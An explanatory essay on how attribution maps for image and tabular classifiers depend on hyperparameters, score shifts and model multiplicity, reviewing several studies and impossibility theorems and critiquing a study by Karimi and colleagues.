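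A map that has to show why the network returned its probabilities must also depend on how the network works, so equal probabilities do not always require equal maps.

### Networks that agree on every input

In other cases step 2 holds. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, start from the softmax function, which turns class scores f₁, f₂ and so on into probabilities:

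pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Adding the same function of the image, s(x), to every score multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by exp(s(x)), so the probabilities stay the same. But the gradient of every score changes by the gradient of s, which can be anything.

For example, suppose an image has two pixels, with values x₁ and x₂, and a network gives it a "ship" score of x₁ and a "truck" score of 0. The gradient of the "ship" score is (1, 0). Adding 5x₂ to both scores changes this gradient to (1, 5), so the map now rates the second pixel five times as important as the first, even though changing the second pixel cannot alter either probability.

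The models f and g differ on most inputs, such as (1, 0), so it is useful to know which one you have. But the two versions of the ship classifier give the same probabilities for every possible image, so the change in the map provides no information about any prediction. Karimi and colleagues' conclusion is correct in this case.

According to Srinivas and Fleuret, the original papers on the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM are among those that use class scores in this way. Training does little to prevent a shift like 5x₂ from arising by accident, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities. Two training runs could therefore end with different shifts.

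Differentiating the log probability instead of the score removes the problem, because the shared term cancels. In the example, the gradient is (1 − p, 0) before and after the shift, where p is the probability of "ship". But this gradient is close to zero when the network is confident, so noise can dominate it. A tiny, rapid ripple in the loss can also change it a lot. For example, adding 0.001 × sin(10,000x) changes the loss by at most 0.001 but changes its derivative by up to 10.

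Srinivas and Fleuret also suggest that score gradients may reflect how typical an image is of a class, rather than the prediction. The exponential of a class score can serve as an unnormalized probability density for images of that class, and adding s(x) to every score changes these densities without changing the classification. To test the idea, they trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using one penalty that brought the densities closer to those of real images and another that pushed them further away. They replaced the pixels that each map ranked as least important and measured how much accuracy the network kept. Maps from the network with the more realistic densities did better than those from an ordinary network, and maps from the network with the less realistic densities did worst. The network with the better maps was the less accurate of the two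 penalized networks, at 72.2% against 74.9%, so map quality did not simply follow accuracy. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using score gradients to interpret classifiers.

### What the direct effect contains

In Karimi and colleagues' definitions, hyperparameters are an input to the training stage but not to the explaining stage. If two sets of hyperparameters produced the same weights, every map would be the same too.

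Hyperparameters can therefore affect the map only through the trained network. The arrow from H to E in the main causal graph stands for a path through the weights, which appears in full in the appendix. The "direct" effect includes both differences like the one between f and g, which a good map should show, and meaningless shifts in the scores. Shuffling the predictions cannot separate the two, because each network keeps its own weights.

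This objection follows from the paper's definitions and is not a published criticism. It also conflicts with a sentence in the results, where Karimi and colleagues say the influence on SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps comes mostly from the hyperparameters, "not from the trained model or the prediction". Under their definitions, the hyperparameters can affect the map only through the trained model.

A perfect method could therefore do badly in the study. If it correctly highlighted the hull for the Adam network and the water for the SGD network, it would show a large direct effect and do much worse than the Identity explanation.

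Karimi and colleagues anticipate part of this problem. They acknowledge that the Identity explanation is useless to people, and that their measure alone could mislead and is not enough to endorse a method. This addresses methods that score well without being useful, but not methods that score badly because they show real differences between networks. They also leave it to the user to decide which hyperparameters should not influence a map. That choice does not solve the problem, because a single hyperparameter, such as the optimizer, can change both what a network relies on and the meaningless shift in its scores.

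### Equally accurate models that work differently

How much of the direct effect is legitimate depends on how much networks with similar predictions differ. Many equally accurate models for one task can work in different ways, which is called model multiplicity. This happens easily when inputs carry overlapping information. If x₁ and x₂ are almost always equal in the data, f and g are equally accurate, and the training data give little reason to prefer either. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that no complete ranking of features can be both faithful and stable when features are collinear, meaning that they vary together, as neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually do. They checked the result in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof.

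Bensmail (2026), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, measured how much one hyperparameter can change an explanation while accuracy stays almost the same. Bensmail fitted 10,000 logistic regressions, which compute a probability from a weighted sum of the inputs, to distinguish tumour samples from normal ones using data on 1,000 genes. There was one model for each combination of 100 L2 regularization strengths and 100 splits of the patients into training and test sets. Strongly and weakly regularized models differed in average accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points.

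Bensmail then ranked the genes with two explanation methods. One was SHAP, which scores a feature by its average contribution to the output across combinations of the other features. This average is the feature's Shapley value, a concept from game theory. The models ranked different genes highest:

| Gene | Splits in the top 50, strong regularization | Splits in the top 50, weak regularization |
|---|---|---|
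| HMGCS2 | 73 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| CCK | 2 of 100 | 87 of 100 |

The SHAP differences must come from the models, because this kind of logistic regression has a single best solution for given data and regularization strength, and SHAP always gives the same explanation for that solution. A shared shift in the scores is also impossible, because each model has only one score. The two groups of models therefore differ much as f and g do.

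However, two equally accurate models can make different predictions for the same patient. Bensmail explained the models on 200 test patients per split who were hard for another model to classify, and the predictions of equally accurate models may well differ for such patients. The experiment shows that a hyperparameter can change what a model relies on, but not how much of the hyperparameter's influence on the explanation bypasses the prediction.

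Averaging explanations over many models is a common response to multiplicity, and Caraker and colleagues recommend a form of it. Bensmail simulated 350 researchers who each averaged explanations over a range of regularization strengths and reported the top 50 genes. Each list was compared with those from single models, and the regularization strength of the best match closely followed the centre of the researcher's range, with a rank correlation of 0.92. In this case, averaging only replaced the influence of one hyperparameter value with that of the chosen range.

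Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, came closer to holding the prediction fixed. (The Rashomon effect is another name for model multiplicity.) They trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in their starting weights, the order of the training data, or the units that dropout switched off, and further pools in which all three varied. For each pair of similarly accurate networks that gave an input the same class, they measured how many of the highest-scoring features the two explanations shared.

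On three tabular datasets, different starting weights generally reduced this overlap the most. On Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, the source of randomness mattered less. Explanations can therefore differ even when the hyperparameters and the predicted class are the same. The model zoo contains none of this variation, because all its networks share one random seed. Apicella and colleagues caution that a low overlap does not prove that two networks work differently. They matched only the predicted class, so the probabilities could still differ.

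Some of the variation can come from the explanation method itself. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) separated this source from model training by changing one random seed at a time. One seed controlled training, and the other selected the 100 background records from which SHAP takes values for the features it leaves out. Retraining the model generally changed the explanations more on two small datasets, with 392 and 988 records, while rerunning SHAP on the same model changed them more on two datasets of about 45,000 records. On one of the large datasets, which concerns consumer credit, two runs for the same applicant disagreed about the most important feature in 42.9% of comparisons for one type of neural network.

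SmoothGrad is the only one of the four methods in Karimi and colleagues' study that includes a random step, so this kind of noise cannot explain the results of the other three.

### Maps that follow the image

The maps may not show differences in what networks rely on. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. They made one training set in which 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, another in which half of each had it, and a third without watermarks.

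Networks trained on the unbalanced set learned to use the watermark. Clark and colleagues measured performance by the chance that a network ranks a random dog photograph as more dog-like than a random cat photograph. The networks trained on the unbalanced set scored 92% on test images with the same imbalance, and 79% when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained on the balanced set scored 89% on both kinds of test image.

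The maps hardly reflected this difference. When the watermark was present, all five methods assigned its area about twice the image's average importance, whatever the training set. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance. Among networks trained with watermarks, whether the watermark had been informative explained only 2% to 3%. The area received the most importance in networks trained without watermarks.

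This result weakens the defence of the direct effect. A map should show whether a network relies on a watermark, but these maps looked nearly the same whether or not the network did. If hyperparameters change the maps a lot while a known difference in reliance changes them little, much of the direct effect may be unrelated to what the networks rely on.

The evidence is incomplete, though. Integrated Gradients is the only method that both studies tested, and it multiplies gradients by pixel values, so a watermark's brightness alone raises the scores. When Clark and colleagues reversed the colour encoding so that dark pixels had high values, Integrated Gradients gave the watermarked area less importance instead of more in networks trained with watermarks. The plain gradient doesn't multiply by pixel values, so it might do better. In the balanced networks, giving the watermark some importance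 may also be correct, because a network has to detect a watermark to discount it.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Kim also co-wrote *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) with Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques and Pang Wei Koh. The paper, published in PNAS in January 2024, is about methods that are both complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and for a baseline. It is linear if the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores.

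Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for moderately rich classes of models, which include neural networks, a user of such methods can do no better than random guessing when inferring how the model behaves. For example, take two models with one input, where model A computes x/2 and model B computes 2x up to x = 1 and 3 − x after that. Both return 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2, so by completeness, Integrated Gradients must give the input a score of 1 in both models. But from x = 2, a small increase in x raises the output of A and lowers the output of B. A user who sees only the score cannot tell which will happen.

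The plain gradient is 0.5 for A and −1 for B, which is the correct answer to this question. It is not a complete method, and Bilodeau and colleagues proved that it can succeed at such local tasks. It may still be misleading about larger changes. SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM are not complete either, so the theorem covers only one of the four methods in Karimi and colleagues' study. The theorem also establishes only that failure is possible for some models in the class, not how often ordinary training produces such models.

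The theorem shows a limit of judging a map by its link to the prediction. Completeness ties the map closely to the output, yet A and B get the same score even though they behave in opposite ways near the input. A map can therefore be uninformative despite a strong link to the prediction, and f and g show that a weak link doesn't make it wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the user's question first. Running the model repeatedly on altered inputs can then answer it better than many attribution methods.

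### One small architecture and four methods

All the networks in Karimi and colleagues' study have the same three-layer design. The most accurate 1% on CIFAR-10 have accuracies from 50% to 57%. The networks that Apicella and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 using ResNet-20, a 20-layer design, averaged about 86%. Part of that gap is because the zoo's images lack colour, but few developers would deploy a network that gets more than four in ten images wrong.

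The zoo's best MNIST networks are much more accurate, at 97% to 98%, but their predictions match so often that the shuffle is least informative for them. The zoo therefore has few networks that are accurate enough to deploy and whose predictions still differ often enough for a good test.

Karimi and colleagues did not test Shapley values or concept-based methods, but suggested both for future work. Concept-based methods measure how much a human concept such as "striped" influences a class score. The problem with step 2 would arise for both. SHAP estimates Shapley values without reading a network's weights, but it runs the network on altered inputs, so with a baseline of (0, 0) it also gives f and g different scores at (1, 1). Concept-based methods use the network's internal activity, which can differ between two networks that make the same prediction.
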